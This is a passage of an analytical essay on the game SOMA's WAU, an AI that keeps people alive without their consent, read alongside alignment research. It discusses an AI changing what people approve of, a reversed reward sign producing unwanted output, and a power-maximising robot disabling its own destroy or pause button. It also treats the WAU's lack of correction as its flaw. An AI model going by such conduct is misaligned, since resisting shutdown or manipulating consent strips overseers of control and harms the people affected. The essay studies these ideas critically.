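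But they are also worse off than Nozick's customers in some ways. The Proxies put them there by force, and the dreamers choose nothing and are never let out. The dream may not be pleasant either. Grace Benfell, writing in Bullet Points Monthly, describes the one Simon enters as dank, dark and incomplete, and less continuous than life on the ARK. LP Archive says that Nadine Masters is slowly withering in the same state. The dreamers also had no chance to ask beforehand whether they could ever leave, a question Young raises about the ARK in *SOMA EP17* (2016) because even an idyllic simulation might become unbearable after a few thousand years.

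### Can a life be worse than none?

The same essay by Nagel also contains the best argument in the WAU's favor. Nagel thought that experience itself has positive value, whether its contents are good or bad, so life can be worth living even when the bad parts are plentiful and the good ones too few to outweigh them. On this view, Amy's consciousness has some value however she feels. But Nagel did not claim that this value always outweighs suffering.

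Many people believe that a life like Amy's is no better than death. Emily Rubin and colleagues (2016) asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients to compare various conditions with death. More than half rated depending on a breathing machine as equal to death or worse, and more than half said the same of being unable to get out of bed. Amy is in both conditions. But people are poor judges of lives they have not lived. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 who rated their own well-being, 47 said they were happy. Those who replied may have been doing better than those who didn't, and many had families and carers, whereas Amy had been alone for a year. Even so, Simon would have to ask Amy whether her life is worse than none, because he can't tell by looking at her.

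The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a life worth continuing from a life worth starting. A person who already exists has plans and attachments that give them reason to endure a lot of hardship, but someone who doesn't exist yet has no such reason to be created and made to endure it. The WAU continued a life when it grew lungs for Amy, and it started a new one, or at least restarted an old one, when it ran Semken's scan in a machine that could barely move. Running the scan needed a much stronger justification than growing the lungs, and it couldn't be justified as a way to save Semken, because he was either still alive or already dead.

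### Sarah Lindwall's request

Lindwall is not yet thirty when Simon meets her, but she looks weathered and starved. She stayed at Tau while her colleagues died, then locked herself in the infirmary with the ARK to protect it from the WAU, and came to depend on the medical equipment there. She is the only one of the five who probably accepted being kept alive, because it let her protect the ARK, and she no longer has that reason once Simon takes it.

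Bernard Williams called the desires that give us a reason to go on living "categorical". Other desires, such as wanting food, depend on our already being alive. Lindwall's last categorical desire seems to have been to guard the ARK. Benfell notes that Lindwall is the only person Simon can kill who asks outright to die, and finds her request unusually calm. Ross had already written in November that Coetzee, a colleague at Tau who had gone out looking for food where everyone knew there was none, "just wanted a chance to die without carrying the responsibility".

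Lindwall's equipment was built to keep her breathing, and it does so whether or not she wants it to. It isn't sinister, but it has the same flaw as the WAU. People have made the same mistake without such a machine. In 2002 the High Court in London heard the case of Ms B, a woman paralysed from the neck down whose doctors had refused for months to switch off her ventilator. The court found that she was competent to decide and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. She moved to another hospital, which did as she asked, and she died that April.

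Humans, like AI, can make the mistake of keeping somebody alive against their will. The cases differ in the chance of correcting it. Ms B could go to court, and Lindwall can ask Simon, although the player may refuse her. Amy had nobody to ask for a year, and the WAU never showed any sign of taking instructions from the people it was keeping alive. Replacing the WAU with an ordinary ventilator would not have helped Amy unless somebody had also come to check on her.

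### Nearly right and worse than indifferent

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, explained in *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence* (2018) why an AI with nearly the right goal might be worse than an indifferent one. An indifferent AI would probably kill people and use the space for something else, while one with exactly the right goal would look after them. Tomasik called the case in between a near miss. There, the AI cares enough about minds to fill the world with them but is partly wrong about what is good for them. Expected suffering may therefore rise before it falls as an AI's goal is brought closer to human values. At about the same time, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in a note on the website Arbital that an AI which fully understood what people value could, through a single sign error, produce what they most dread.

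A harmless version of that error happened in 2019, when Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and also of a penalty that would normally have stopped the model from drifting away from natural language. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, because the raters had instructions to give such text very low marks. The researchers were asleep and found out only after the training had finished. The training could lead the model to such text only because it included accurate information about what the raters disliked.

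The first of several objections to Tomasik's argument is that a slightly wrong goal will usually produce a worthless world with nobody in it to suffer. To cause suffering, a near miss has to keep minds in existence but get their welfare wrong. That is a rather specific mistake, though an instruction to preserve life makes it more likely.

An indifferent AI might also cause suffering, since it could simulate people to predict them or build workers that feel pain, and would have no reason to stop. An AI that had learned its goal from people would probably have picked up their dislike of suffering, which is one of the most widely shared human traits. The near miss is then more of a danger for short written instructions like the WAU's protocol than for goals learned from a lot of human behaviour.

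The argument also doesn't prove that people should stop trying to aim an AI well. Suppose that trying leads to a good outcome of value G with probability *p* and to a near miss of badness S with probability *q*, and that an indifferent AI counts as zero. Trying is better on average if *p*G is greater than *q*S. With a 50 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a near miss, the near miss would have to be more than five times as bad as success is good for trying to be a mistake. Someone who gives suffering much more weight than happiness might accept that it is that bad. Tomasik was unsure whether work on AI alignment reduces suffering on balance.

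The WAU is a small-scale near miss. Ross claims that humanity will suffer forever if the WAU survives. Young, in *SOMA EP16* (2016), did not see what Ross meant, since the last human had just died and the WAU had left the ARK alone. Ross's claim makes sense only if the WAU keeps making copies of people and never lets one die.

### Adding happiness or consent

In his interview with Kotaku Australia, Grip made fun of the obvious fix, which is to tell the WAU that people must be happy as well as alive: "Oh, we need some happiness, too? Just inject the right drugs into them." Shamus Young's blog quotes a similar question about robots with human minds: if their needs are easy to meet, what would stop them from pressing a pleasure button all day?

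The joke is fair, but the repair would have relieved some suffering. A drugged Amy would not be in distress, and neither would Carl's copy if its mind could be adjusted in the same way. A hedonist would consider the problem solved, but everyone else would still see a failure, though a smaller one, because the station would have changed from something like hell into Nozick's experience machine. The repair would also remove the main evidence that anything was wrong, because nobody on the station would complain.

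Requiring consent would address a different part of the problem, but the rule would need an exception for unconscious patients, or the WAU would have had to let Amy die. Hospitals treat unconscious patients assuming they would want to live, and ask for consent when they wake. Under that rule, the WAU could have grown the lungs and then asked Amy whether to go on. It would not have been allowed to touch the crew of Theta, who were awake and running away.

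Consent is harder with copies, because nobody can ask a copy's permission before it exists. The WAU could have asked the person it was scanning, and then asked the copy whether it wanted to continue. But the copy's answer would only be meaningful if it knew what it was. Carl's copy believes it has arms and legs, so its agreement would mean very little, and telling it the truth might be very cruel.

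An AI could also satisfy the rule dishonestly. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI which aims at human approval has an incentive to change what people approve of, since this can be easier than solving their problems. The WAU strongly influenced Akers, who came to want what it seemed to be offering, and with enough structure gel it might have got anybody to consent.

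### Preserving the power to choose

Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to protect people's agency separately from whatever else they pursue. They define a person's agency as the future availability of goals that the person can achieve and that contribute to their well-being. Each goal gets a value that reflects its worth and the person's chances of reaching it, and the person's agency is the sum of these values. When an action makes a goal less valuable or harder to reach, the formula multiplies the goal's remaining value by a penalty factor. The AI then chooses the action with the highest total of ordinary reward and the agency of everyone affected.

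The researchers tested this worry in simulations. A simulated human chose repeatedly among four options that paid equally well on average, while the human's preferences drifted at random. Without an AI, all four options stayed in use. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whatever it expected the human to value most, and let each recommendation shift the human's preferences by one two-hundredth as much as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the human came to choose one option almost exclusively. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the values preserved the choices, a result the researchers call trivial. The simulations involved no real people, so they show that the effect can happen but not how strong it would be.

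Mitelut and colleagues introduced the penalty to stop gains in one goal from excusing the complete loss of another, but it fails to do so as written. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 11 and destroys the other. The total rises from 10 to 11, and the penalty changes nothing because it multiplies the value of the destroyed goal, which is now zero. Subtracting a penalty for each loss would work better.

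With that correction, their rule would probably have protected the people at Theta, who had many goals while awake but couldn't reach any of them asleep. It would not have stopped the WAU from growing Amy's lungs, since death would have left her with no goals she could reach. But it would have given the WAU a reason to do more for her, such as finding a way for her to move. The rule works less well for the robots, because the formula adds up everybody's agency. If copies count as people, even a wretched copy with one achievable goal would raise the total.

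*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) goes further and makes human power the AI's whole objective. The AI estimates the probability *V* that a person could bring about each of the many things they might want, without trying to find out which they do want. It squares these probabilities and adds them up to get a total X. The person's power, in bits, is log₂ X. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or one bit. If the choice is instead between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or zero bits. The measure therefore rewards making people's choices reliable.

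The AI adds up 1/X for everyone and tries to keep the sum low. A person with two options adds ½, and a person with only one adds 1, so taking away someone's last choice raises the sum by ½. No benefit to a person who already has two or more options can make up for that, because that person adds at most ½ to begin with. The AI also favours better actions without always taking the best one, which is meant to stop it from pushing anything the measure overlooks to an extreme.

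Heitzig and Potham tried this in a small grid world, where a locked door blocked a simulated human from most of the places it might want to go. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the human was heading. The test had only one human and one door, so it was much simpler than an undersea station. They derived other behaviour by analysis, such as the robot sometimes asking for confirmation before obeying an order and avoiding offering people more options than they could handle.

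This objective would have ruled out the assault on Theta even more firmly, unless the WAU expected the crew to lose all their choices anyway. It would also have given the WAU little reason to keep Amy immobile for a year, because a life without choices scores no better than a certain death. Ross is the best of the WAU's four results by this measure, but he wants to destroy the WAU, and the objective is less helpful with that problem. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to disable its own destroy button unless it thinks people are very unlikely to press it. A robot that considers itself very helpful might disable its pause button too. The WAU ran the life support, so it could have justified disabling both buttons.

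Lindwall would be a hard case for it as well. The robot would give people the means to harm themselves only if it believed that they were rational and most probably would not use them, and Lindwall intends to use them. But she has so few choices left that little would be lost by this measure if she died, so the robot might let her. Or it might rebuild her, as the WAU rebuilt Ross, to give her more choices, regardless of what she had said about dying.

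Creating copies would have the opposite effect from the one it has under the first proposal. Each extra person adds to a sum that the AI is designed to keep low, so if copies count as people, the WAU would have had a reason not to start Carl's copy. For the same reason, it is important to keep the dead in the calculation, because otherwise a death could improve the score. If copies don't count, the robot on the floor has no power to protect, and its screams don't affect the result. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach, like any other approach to alignment, leaves open who counts as human.

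## Was the WAU a better hope than the ARK, and should it be destroyed?

Many players accept that the WAU did harm but think it deserved more time. Kotaku Australia called this the most heated discussion on the game's subreddit in 2015 and quoted the player 1-1is0 to explain the argument. On this view, the WAU treats every running copy as a separate human being and almost never shuts one down. The wretched robots are early attempts that it learns from, and Simon-2 shows how close it had come to succeeding. With more time, it would have made more robots like him and perhaps found robot bodies for the living survivors too.

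Grip had not expected this reaction or written the game with it in mind. He said that "tons of people" were siding with the WAU, and he imitated them saying that the ARK is a crap project, that life in space would be hellish, and that Simon is getting better by the day and will repopulate the Earth. Grip had never taken that view himself. He added, "But, shit, that argument is pretty good!", though he did not say that the WAU would have succeeded.

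### The case for more time

The same player had already made the case in 19 points on Frictional's forum, three days after the game came out. One point that deserved more attention is that a scan leaves the person in the chair where they were, so the ARK does nothing for them. A machine trying to save the crew would have to keep their bodies alive as well as collect scans. 1minus1is0 thinks the WAU understood this, which would explain why it took such trouble over people whose scans it already had.

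Other points go well beyond the evidence. 1minus1is0 predicts that the WAU would have learned to move living minds into robots, and calls Simon-2 the first of a "New Humanity" that could settle the solar system. Kein, another player, said this read like fan fiction. In *So what was the point of Johan Ross, site Alpha* on Steam, Eourist (2024) asked whether the game ever implies that the WAU could rebuild society. Slithersy, who had raised the possibility, admitted that it was fan speculation.

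Two of the defenders' claims are also hard to reconcile. If every copy is a person, then so is every failed attempt, and the WAU keeps its failures running. If one attempt in 50 turned out as well as Simon-2, each success would come with 49 people in something like the condition of Carl Semken's copy for as long as the power lasted. Daemian Lucifer, commenting on Young's blog, added that the failures use up resources the WAU could have put into better attempts. Another commenter, Peter H. Coffin, pointed out that the copies Simon meets ask for help or relief, and none asks to be turned off. That is a good reason not to shut them down for their own good, but it does little to justify making more of them.

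Nobody could tell the WAU that it was making a mistake, either. In *Weren't the crew already doomed before WAU*, a thread started by cantremember (2016), Abion47 notes that the station has no terminals for talking to it, and that the only people who communicated with it had swallowed so much gel that they were losing their minds. Ross could once alter its code with the needles around the core, but they may have been useless by the time Simon arrived. According to SOMA Wiki, the swelling core shattered its support, fell to the floor and grew hard black scales.

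A system that nobody corrects can only learn by its own standard. If the WAU counted people as saved once they were breathing and thinking, ten more years of practice would have produced more people in that state. The deaths of the whole Omicron staff were probably an accident, and they left nobody who could explain to the WAU what had gone wrong.

### How much does Simon-2 prove?

Simon-2 can hold a conversation, make plans and use his hands. Soon after waking, he restarts the Upsilon power plant, which the WAU had not managed to do. The plant had been off for 143 days, according to the computer log in *Timeline of events in SOMA*.

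But one success doesn't show that the WAU was learning. Suppose each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of producing a sane copy by luck. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, so a machine that learned nothing would probably have produced somebody like Simon-2 eventually. Failures that became steadily less bad, or a second success soon after the first, would be better evidence of learning, but the WAU turned Jin Yoshida into a monster four weeks before Simon-2 woke.

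Abion47 thinks luck is the more likely explanation. In this view, the WAU loaded scans into every suitable machine, ran out of machines, and tried whatever was left, including a corpse. Abion47 counts only three of the WAU's creations, Ross, Catherine and Simon, as not comatose, murderous or delirious. Catherine's expert knowledge of brain scans may have kept her sane. Simon lacked that knowledge, but he had a human shape and no living original to meet, advantages the WAU may not have planned.

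Simon-3 is also a chip in a corpse held together with structure gel, and he is as lucid as Simon-2. That suggests the design works, at least for Simon's mind. But Catherine made Simon-3, with Simon's help, so the design is a weaker reason to keep the WAU than its defenders suppose. Nobody has seen how long the design lasts, because Simon-2 wakes on 9 May and the story ends on 11 May. Abion47 guesses that such a body has weeks at most before the battery runs out or the flesh decays.

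The station was wearing out too. cantremember estimates that its power would last another decade or two and thinks the crew were doomed with or without the WAU. Another player, wtcelesta, was less gloomy about food, because Omicron had fish farms and Akers had lived alone at Delta for five months. Robots don't need food, but they do need electricity and spare parts. wtcelesta imagines the WAU making more copies as clear-headed as Simon, with the old engineers' knowledge, who could repair the power station. This is the most plausible route to recovery anyone has proposed, but the WAU would have to repeat its one good result several times before the plant fails.

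### The ARK on the same terms

The ARK does better on consent. The WAU took its first scans from people who thought they were steering machinery, while Catherine asked for volunteers. When her team reached Tau, Ross thought the idea "silly, but endearing", and he and the other survivors agreed to be scanned. But Salisbury, on the Blog of the APA, concluded that the crew members Simon wakes at Theta had not understood what they were agreeing to. They expected to get up from the chair, and did not realize that somebody else would wake with the same expectation.

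They also had no say in who would join them. LP Archive records that Jasper Hill, of the ARK team, worried about how the scans from Tau would get on with those from Omicron, whose originals had in effect left the people at Tau to starve.

SOMA Wiki says the ARK could "in theory" last thousands of years on solar power, with batteries that could last a couple of decades. Firethorn, a Steam user who claims to know satellite technology, thought it would be lucky to last a couple of centuries, and spared the WAU for that reason. Even a couple of centuries is longer than the decade or two the station has left. But nobody in the game has tested the satellite in space, and Pedersen feared it would not survive the launch.

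It is also unclear whether the people inside the ARK can maintain it. In *Maybe the Ark is not a bad place to live*, Omnitool (2015) recalled Catherine saying that she would deploy the solar panels and stabilise the trajectory after the launch, and pointed to diagrams of a robotic arm. So somebody on board can probably operate the satellite. But cantremember replied that an arm is little use without spare parts, which the residents cannot get. Mudbill wondered why nobody had fitted a camera, since the characters say that people on the ARK will know nothing of the world outside.

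The WAU has an advantage here, because Simon-2 can open a door, repair a plant or decide to destroy his maker, while the people on the ARK can do nothing for the Earth or for anyone left on it. The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts (2016) called both of the game's endings nihilistic and the sunlit one "way more depressing if you stop to think about it". A reader of his blog called the ARK a digital tombstone. That seems too harsh for a place where about 50 people may live contentedly for centuries, but it is a fair judgement of the ARK as a future for humanity. Neither project has a known way of producing anyone new. Omnitool imagined children on the ARK who would combine their parents' traits, but nothing in the game confirms this.

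Simon-4 finds a questionnaire with eight multiple-choice questions soon after he wakes on the ARK. The early questions ask about his body, his mind and his senses, and whether it troubles him that he is no longer strictly human. The seventh asks whether this will be a life worth living, and one possible answer is "Yes, but with less meaning". The last is "Would you rather be removed from the project and accept death?" He can answer no, yes, or that he needs to think about it.

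The WAU never asked anybody that question. The survey is flawed, though, because a new arrival has been on the ARK for only minutes, and nothing shows who would read the answers or carry out a request to be removed. The player can also walk past the terminal, according to the walkthrough on SOMA Archive. Still, Catherine's team had considered that somebody might not want to be saved.

For the people it carries, the ARK is therefore the better project. The WAU is the better hope only for someone who wants people to go on living on Earth, and only if it can repeat what it did with Simon-2. The two projects are compatible. A reader of Kotaku Australia suggested launching the ARK and leaving the WAU running in case it fixed its flaws, and the game allows this.

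### Did Catherine make the WAU's mistake?

Eourist sees both the WAU and the ARK as desperate attempts to keep humanity alive, depending on what one means by "humanity" and "alive". AmbiGaming Corner also treats them as parallel and describes Catherine as having good intentions but "kind of failing even as she succeeded". The suicides are the main evidence of that failure.

In June 2103 Catherine wrote in her journal that she would "save humanity" by building a capsule to hold everybody on PATHOS-II. After Sarang killed himself on 12 July, the project stopped for 17 days. When Robin Bass died after her scan on 26 August, Strohmeier warned Catherine that one more suicide would end the project. Three days later Catherine scanned the next volunteer. Guy Konrad then killed himself in the pilot seat, and Catherine tried to cover it up with Strasky's help. According to LP Archive, she decided to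 launch the ARK even though Strohmeier had suspended the project indefinitely.

By then she was behaving rather like the WAU. She had a goal she could measure in scans, and she treated the deaths as a threat to the project when they should have made her question how she was running it. She could have made sure each volunteer knew before the scan that the person in the chair always stays behind.

The likeness has limits. The ARK didn't need anyone to die, whereas the WAU's robots suffered because of what it had made them into. Catherine also understood the objections to what she was doing, and for a time she obeyed the people who told her to stop. Her colleagues could argue with her, as they did at Phi, though the argument ended with Pedersen killing her. She would not give up on a good idea, and a security chief who had acted sooner might have saved several lives, but the WAU had no security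 chief to stop it.

### Ross and the poisoned gel

Ross had helped free the WAU from outside control, but in an undated log titled "Termination" he concluded that the project had to end: "It can be done. I just need to get some help from Omicron." He did not trust a machine to understand what it means to be human, and he expected the suffering to continue as long as the WAU existed.

He got help by reaching the staff through their dreams while his body lay at Omicron, according to LP Archive. Raleigh Herber became obsessed with Alpha and began questioning her colleagues about structure gel. They produced a batch of the gel that LP Archive calls "deprogrammed", which suggests that somebody had removed the WAU's instructions. TV Tropes says Herber encoded it to be poisonous. How it kills the WAU remains unexplained. Herber died before she could deliver it, and it ended up in Simon's suit.

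At Alpha, Simon can use the gel by putting his arm into the heart of the WAU, or he can walk round it to a door at the back. According to SOMA Archive's walkthrough, he blacks out and wakes in the same room either way, and he gets a second chance if he has not used the gel. If he does use it, he loses his hand and Ross turns on him.

The accounts differ over what Ross does if Simon refuses. SOMA Wiki says Ross tries to force him, while Abion47 remembers Ross trying to kill Simon whether or not he refuses. The creature that kills Ross then chases Simon to Phi, whatever Simon chose. The wiki says an enraged WAU ordered the attack, although the same article denies that the WAU can think.

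Poisoning the WAU changes very little afterwards. Catherine assures Simon, who has lost his hand, that he will have it back on the ARK. The launch, the quarrel in the dark and the scene after the credits are the same either way. Eourist, who had poisoned the WAU, asked, "and that's it?" The creatures are still active after the poisoning. MechaCrash, another commenter on Young's blog, explained that poison takes time.

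Ross wants Simon dead because he believes the WAU could learn from Simon how to resist the poison. He therefore agrees with the WAU's defenders that it learns. But Simon escapes, so by Ross's reasoning, even a player who poisons the WAU can't be sure that it will die.

### Ending the suffering or keeping the chance

If the poison works, destroying the WAU ends the suffering of the people it keeps alive, mostly by ending their lives. Sparing it leaves a small chance that it will one day produce people who live well. The more a recovery could achieve, the smaller the chance needed to justify sparing the WAU.

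As an invented example, suppose a year of good life counts as +10 and a year of misery as −5, and 20 people on PATHOS-II are miserable. If the power lasts another ten years, sparing the WAU subtracts 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 points. Suppose also that a recovery would give 30 other people good lives for those ten years, which adds 30 × 10 × 10 = 3,000 points. The player should then spare the WAU only if the chance of recovery is better than one in three. Simon-2 alone isn't enough evidence for a chance that high.

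A defender will say that this is too timid. If the WAU solved the power problem and made 1,000 people who lived well for a century, the recovery would be worth 1,000,000, and a chance of one in 1,000 would be enough to justify sparing it. But a WAU that could do this could also make 1,000 people who lived miserably for a century, which would be worth -500,000. Sparing it would then make sense only if success were more than about half as likely as failure on that scale. Decius, another commenter on Young's blog, expected failure and thought that the WAU would keep moving away from anything a person might want, because it already seemed to count the people encased in gel as successes.

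The sea creatures add to the case for destroying the WAU. kibble, a Steam user, thought that without it the Earth would have millennia of natural peace in which life could evolve again. Felblood, who defended the WAU on Young's blog, took the station's counts of whales and squid to show that both had vanished after the impact and reappeared only when the WAU got loose. If so, there may be less natural life left to protect than kibble hoped, and some of it may depend on the gel.

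Felblood also gave the WAU credit for letting Simon choose, since it stays silent while Ross shouts at him. Its silence is weak evidence that it respected his freedom, and Daemian Lucifer asked whether the WAU even knew that Simon was carrying poison.

The assumption most likely to change the answer is about the sleepers under Theta. Another commenter, Quent, heard some of them murmuring happily, and Simon's dream there briefly returns him to his old life. If ten of the 20 people in the example are asleep and content, at +5 a year each, they cancel out the misery of the other ten. Sparing the WAU for the station's last decade then does no net harm, so any chance of recovery justifies it. If the dreams are bad, or if a contented dream counts for little, the evidence favours using the gel. Simon can't find out which is true, and if he leaves Alpha without acting, nobody else is left to do it.

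## Was Soma made, and has it been read, as a story about AI safety?

Frictional was thinking about the control of AI before Soma came out. On 18 September 2015, four days before release, the studio published an article on PlayStation Blog about the ideas behind the game. One of the article's three sections is titled "The dangers of controlling AI".

Frictional began there with HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The difficulty starts with machines much simpler than HAL, such as the self-driving car that has to choose between its passenger and other people, though people thinking about AI tend to imagine something like HAL, which understands human wishes. The studio expected the problem to get harder as machines became more intelligent. It warned that even the sanctity of life, which people like to think of as fundamental, might mean nothing to a very intelligent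 AI, and gave the paperclip maximiser as an example.

The WAU behaves as if keeping people alive mattered more than anything else, so this warning doesn't quite describe it. It has one of the values the studio was worried about, but it is dangerous because it lacks the others.

After the release, Grip explained to Kotaku Australia how the WAU reasons. He said a machine with a purpose may do fine in one situation, but if "the rest of the world dies" its directive might get "a bit weird", even though it is only following its instructions. He blamed the difficulty of programming nuances. His explanation is close to a misspecified goal, the diagnosis that best fits the game's documents. He was probably not thinking of goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns the wrong lesson from good instructions, because he spoke of intentions that people code into a machine and said nothing about how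 a machine learns.

Grip directed the game, so this is good evidence of what Frictional intended. It is weaker evidence about the story, because the game never shows the WAU's instructions and players can reasonably read the documents differently.

Kotaku also reported that the paperclip thought experiment partly inspired the WAU. It didn't quote Grip on this point, but Frictional had used the same example before release, so the claim is credible. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which made the example famous, can't have been the starting point, because it came out in 2014 and Frictional had begun work on Soma around 2010.

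### Consciousness came first

When Grip described the game as a whole, he usually talked about consciousness. The summary of his Game Developers Conference talk, *SOMA - Crafting Existential Dread*, describes the game's purpose as exploring consciousness, the self and what it means to be human, and doesn't mention AI. Ten days after release, Frictional Games called the same exploration the game's main unique feature. Grip told Game Developer that development started with the premise of a character who scans his brain and ends up somewhere else. The copying was therefore part of the game from the beginning. The WAU may have been added later to explain how Simon got to PATHOS-II, though Grip didn't say so.

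In one interview, Jodi Mullen's *SOMA and the evolution of survival horror in videogames* (2015), Grip seems to give AI the same standing, listing "consciousness, AI and personal identity" as what the whole game is about. But a game about AI could be about whether a machine can have experiences or about whether people can get it to do what they want. Grip mostly discussed the first question. VideoGamer's *Horror from philosophy* reports his point that a player who accepts that Simon is conscious at PATHOS-II has already accepted that an AI can be conscious. Later in the Mullen interview, he said that consciousness had interested him for almost 20 years and was the basis of the game.

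The need to avoid spoilers may have given AI more prominence before the release than it has in the game. Grip complained afterwards that he could never give an example of how Soma handles its themes without spoiling a big part of it, and that journalists didn't seem to take him seriously when he spoke in general terms. Controlling AI was much easier to discuss, since Frictional could use a car and paperclips as examples without revealing anything about Simon. Still, Grip gave Kotaku much the same account of the WAU once the game was out. He had a real interest in the control of AI, but in the game it mainly concerns one character, while questions about consciousness come up in nearly every conversation Simon has.

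### Influences, and an older story about machines that protect people

Grip told Mullen that the biggest influences on Soma were the novelists China Miéville, Greg Egan, Peter Watts and Philip K. Dick. He also named the philosophers Daniel Dennett, David Chalmers, Thomas Metzinger and John Searle.

Most of these names relate to the game's copying of minds. In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), people run copies of themselves in a simulated world, much as Catherine plans to do with the ARK. Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that nobody has a self, only the brain's model of one. Chalmers is known for asking why physical processes come with any experience at all.

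Dennett thought that anything organised in the right way, including a machine, would have a mind, while Searle denied that running a program could ever be enough. Soma follows Dennett's view, because the player spends nearly the whole game as a running copy of a man's mind and sees the world through the copy's eyes.

The PlayStation Blog article suggests why this interested Frictional. One section describes anosognosia, a condition in which a person with a paralysed arm insists that it works. When a doctor asks them to move it, they may make an excuse or deny that the arm is theirs. The robots at Upsilon make the same kind of mistake about their whole bodies, and players see this before they learn much about the WAU.

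Grip didn't name Bostrom or Yudkowsky to Mullen, but he said there were many other influences. One of the novelists he did name, Watts, had already written about an AI that learns the wrong goal. His *Starfish* (1999) is about workers at a power station on the ocean floor. In it, people entrust a decision about a dangerous microbe to a "smart gel", a computer grown from brain cells. The gel has learned from earlier work to prefer simple systems to complex ones, so it may favour the microbe over the rest of life on Earth. The setting, the gel and the misplaced trust all resemble Soma, but Grip didn't tell Mullen which of Watts's books he had in mind.

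When Watts wrote about the game in 2016, he recognised a bit of himself in it, but thought that he and its makers might simply have been inspired by the same questions. The growths on the station also reminded him of the Melding Plague in Alastair Reynolds's *Revelation Space*, and Simon's body reminded him of the armoured suit in the game *Crysis 2*. Watts had written the novel of *Crysis 2*, but he took the idea for the suit from Richard Morgan's script.

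A much earlier story has a plot closer to the WAU's. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in an American town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They do the housework, then stop people from driving or doing anything else that might hurt them. If somebody remains unhappy, the humanoids operate on that person's brain. Their inventor, Sledge, had made their central control impossible for people to alter because he feared somebody would misuse it. He tries to destroy it but fails, and the humanoids operate on him too. Afterwards he is cheerful and no longer believes he invented them.

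Sledge resembles Ross, who helped free the WAU from outside control and later wanted it dead. The WAU and Williamson's humanoids both take a reasonable instruction much too far. But the humanoids are polite, skilful and concerned with happiness, and the people in their care are healthy. They are something like the improvement Grip joked about, a machine that also makes people happy, and the result is still horrifying because nobody is allowed to do anything. The WAU has the opposite fault, since it lets Simon wander the ocean floor in great danger but does little about the misery of the people it keeps alive.

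Williamson later said that his story came from a feeling, just after the Second World War, that technology created with the best intentions might have disastrous consequences. Grip made almost the same point about the WAU. He didn't mention Williamson to Mullen and could easily have reached the idea without reading him, since anyone who imagines a machine with a single protective duty may arrive at a similar plot.

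### Sales, reviews and the trouble with monsters

Soma sold well for such an unusual game. By Frictional's count, it sold about 92,000 copies in its first ten days. It needed to sell nearly 300,000 to recover its costs. In *SOMA – One Year Later*, the studio reported just over 450,000 sales and a profit, even though the game had cost well over ten times as much as *Amnesia: The Dark Descent*. After two years Frictional put the total at 650,000, counting every download as a sale. Its average critics' score on Metacritic was 85 soon after release and 84 a year later. By 2026, 95 per cent of nearly 36,000 user reviews on Steam were positive.

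Grip had worried most about how people would receive the themes, but even lukewarm reviewers praised the story. In the first ten days, the most common complaint was that the game wasn't scary enough. Grip thought the phrase "from the creators of Amnesia" had led people to expect a similar game. A year later, people who disliked Soma nearly always blamed the encounters with monsters, which Grip did not regard as central. But one player asked for a refund because hurting an innocent robot to progress had made them cry.

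Many of the monsters result from the WAU's work, so they could have led more people to think about its goal. But a player hiding from Jin Yoshida at Tau has little time to wonder why the WAU made him what he is. Watts took the monsters for failed prototypes by an AI trying to create a second humanity, and complained that they do nothing for the story except frighten the player and slow things down. Grace Benfell defended them in Bullet Points Monthly, arguing that a game about death needs an immediate threat as well as an abstract one. Both judged the monsters as parts of a horror game, which is also how most players seem to have met them.

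Some players used a Steam mod called "Wuss Mode" to remove the danger from the game. Frictional had considered something similar before release. Grip told VideoGamer that he had expected an official version to make the game worse, but changed his mind once the team worked out new, non-lethal behaviour for the creatures. Frictional released this version as Safe Mode in 2017, and Grip described it as a way to explore the philosophy without the fear of being killed. Safe Mode also makes the WAU a little easier to understand, because creatures that leave Simon alive fit better with a machine that is supposed to preserve people.

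### What critics made of the WAU

Few of the people who wrote about Soma treated the WAU as an AI problem. A Kotaku Australia writer did so at length, drawing on Bostrom, and asked what happens when a machine told to protect people goes far beyond what its programmers expected. The writer didn't blame the WAU for its actions, but still preferred to leave on the ARK.

AmbiGaming Corner's author, who writes as Athena, went further than the other essayists. She pointed out that the WAU has to "save humanity" when even human beings can't work out what that would mean. Grip thought the nuances would be hard to program, but Athena saw a deeper problem because she doubted that anyone knows what they are. If she is right, better programmers could not have fixed the WAU's goal unless somebody had first settled what a good life is.

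Athena's first job was caring for people with profound disabilities, some of whom were in constant pain. Most had survived as infants because doctors took extraordinary measures. She and her colleagues used to ask one another when living becomes merely existing, and she thought the WAU treated existing as enough. However, she wrongly counted Sarah Lindwall among the people the WAU was keeping alive. Lindwall's case is closer to those of Athena's patients.

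VideoGamer devoted one sentence to the WAU, noting that it interprets its directive "quite… flexibly", and then returned to the subject of identity. Game Developer discussed whether it is wrong to hurt the robots but left out the WAU, which made them.

Salisbury, the philosopher who wrote about the launch of the ARK, described the WAU as "a kind of mechanistic cancer" that produces things to run away from. She was interested in copying, and she advised refusing a brain scan because nobody can know what will later happen to the data. That is a sensible response to the story of Simon, who agreed to Munshi's research in Toronto and woke up in a corpse. But her warning would apply just as well if a person, rather than the WAU, had loaded the scan.

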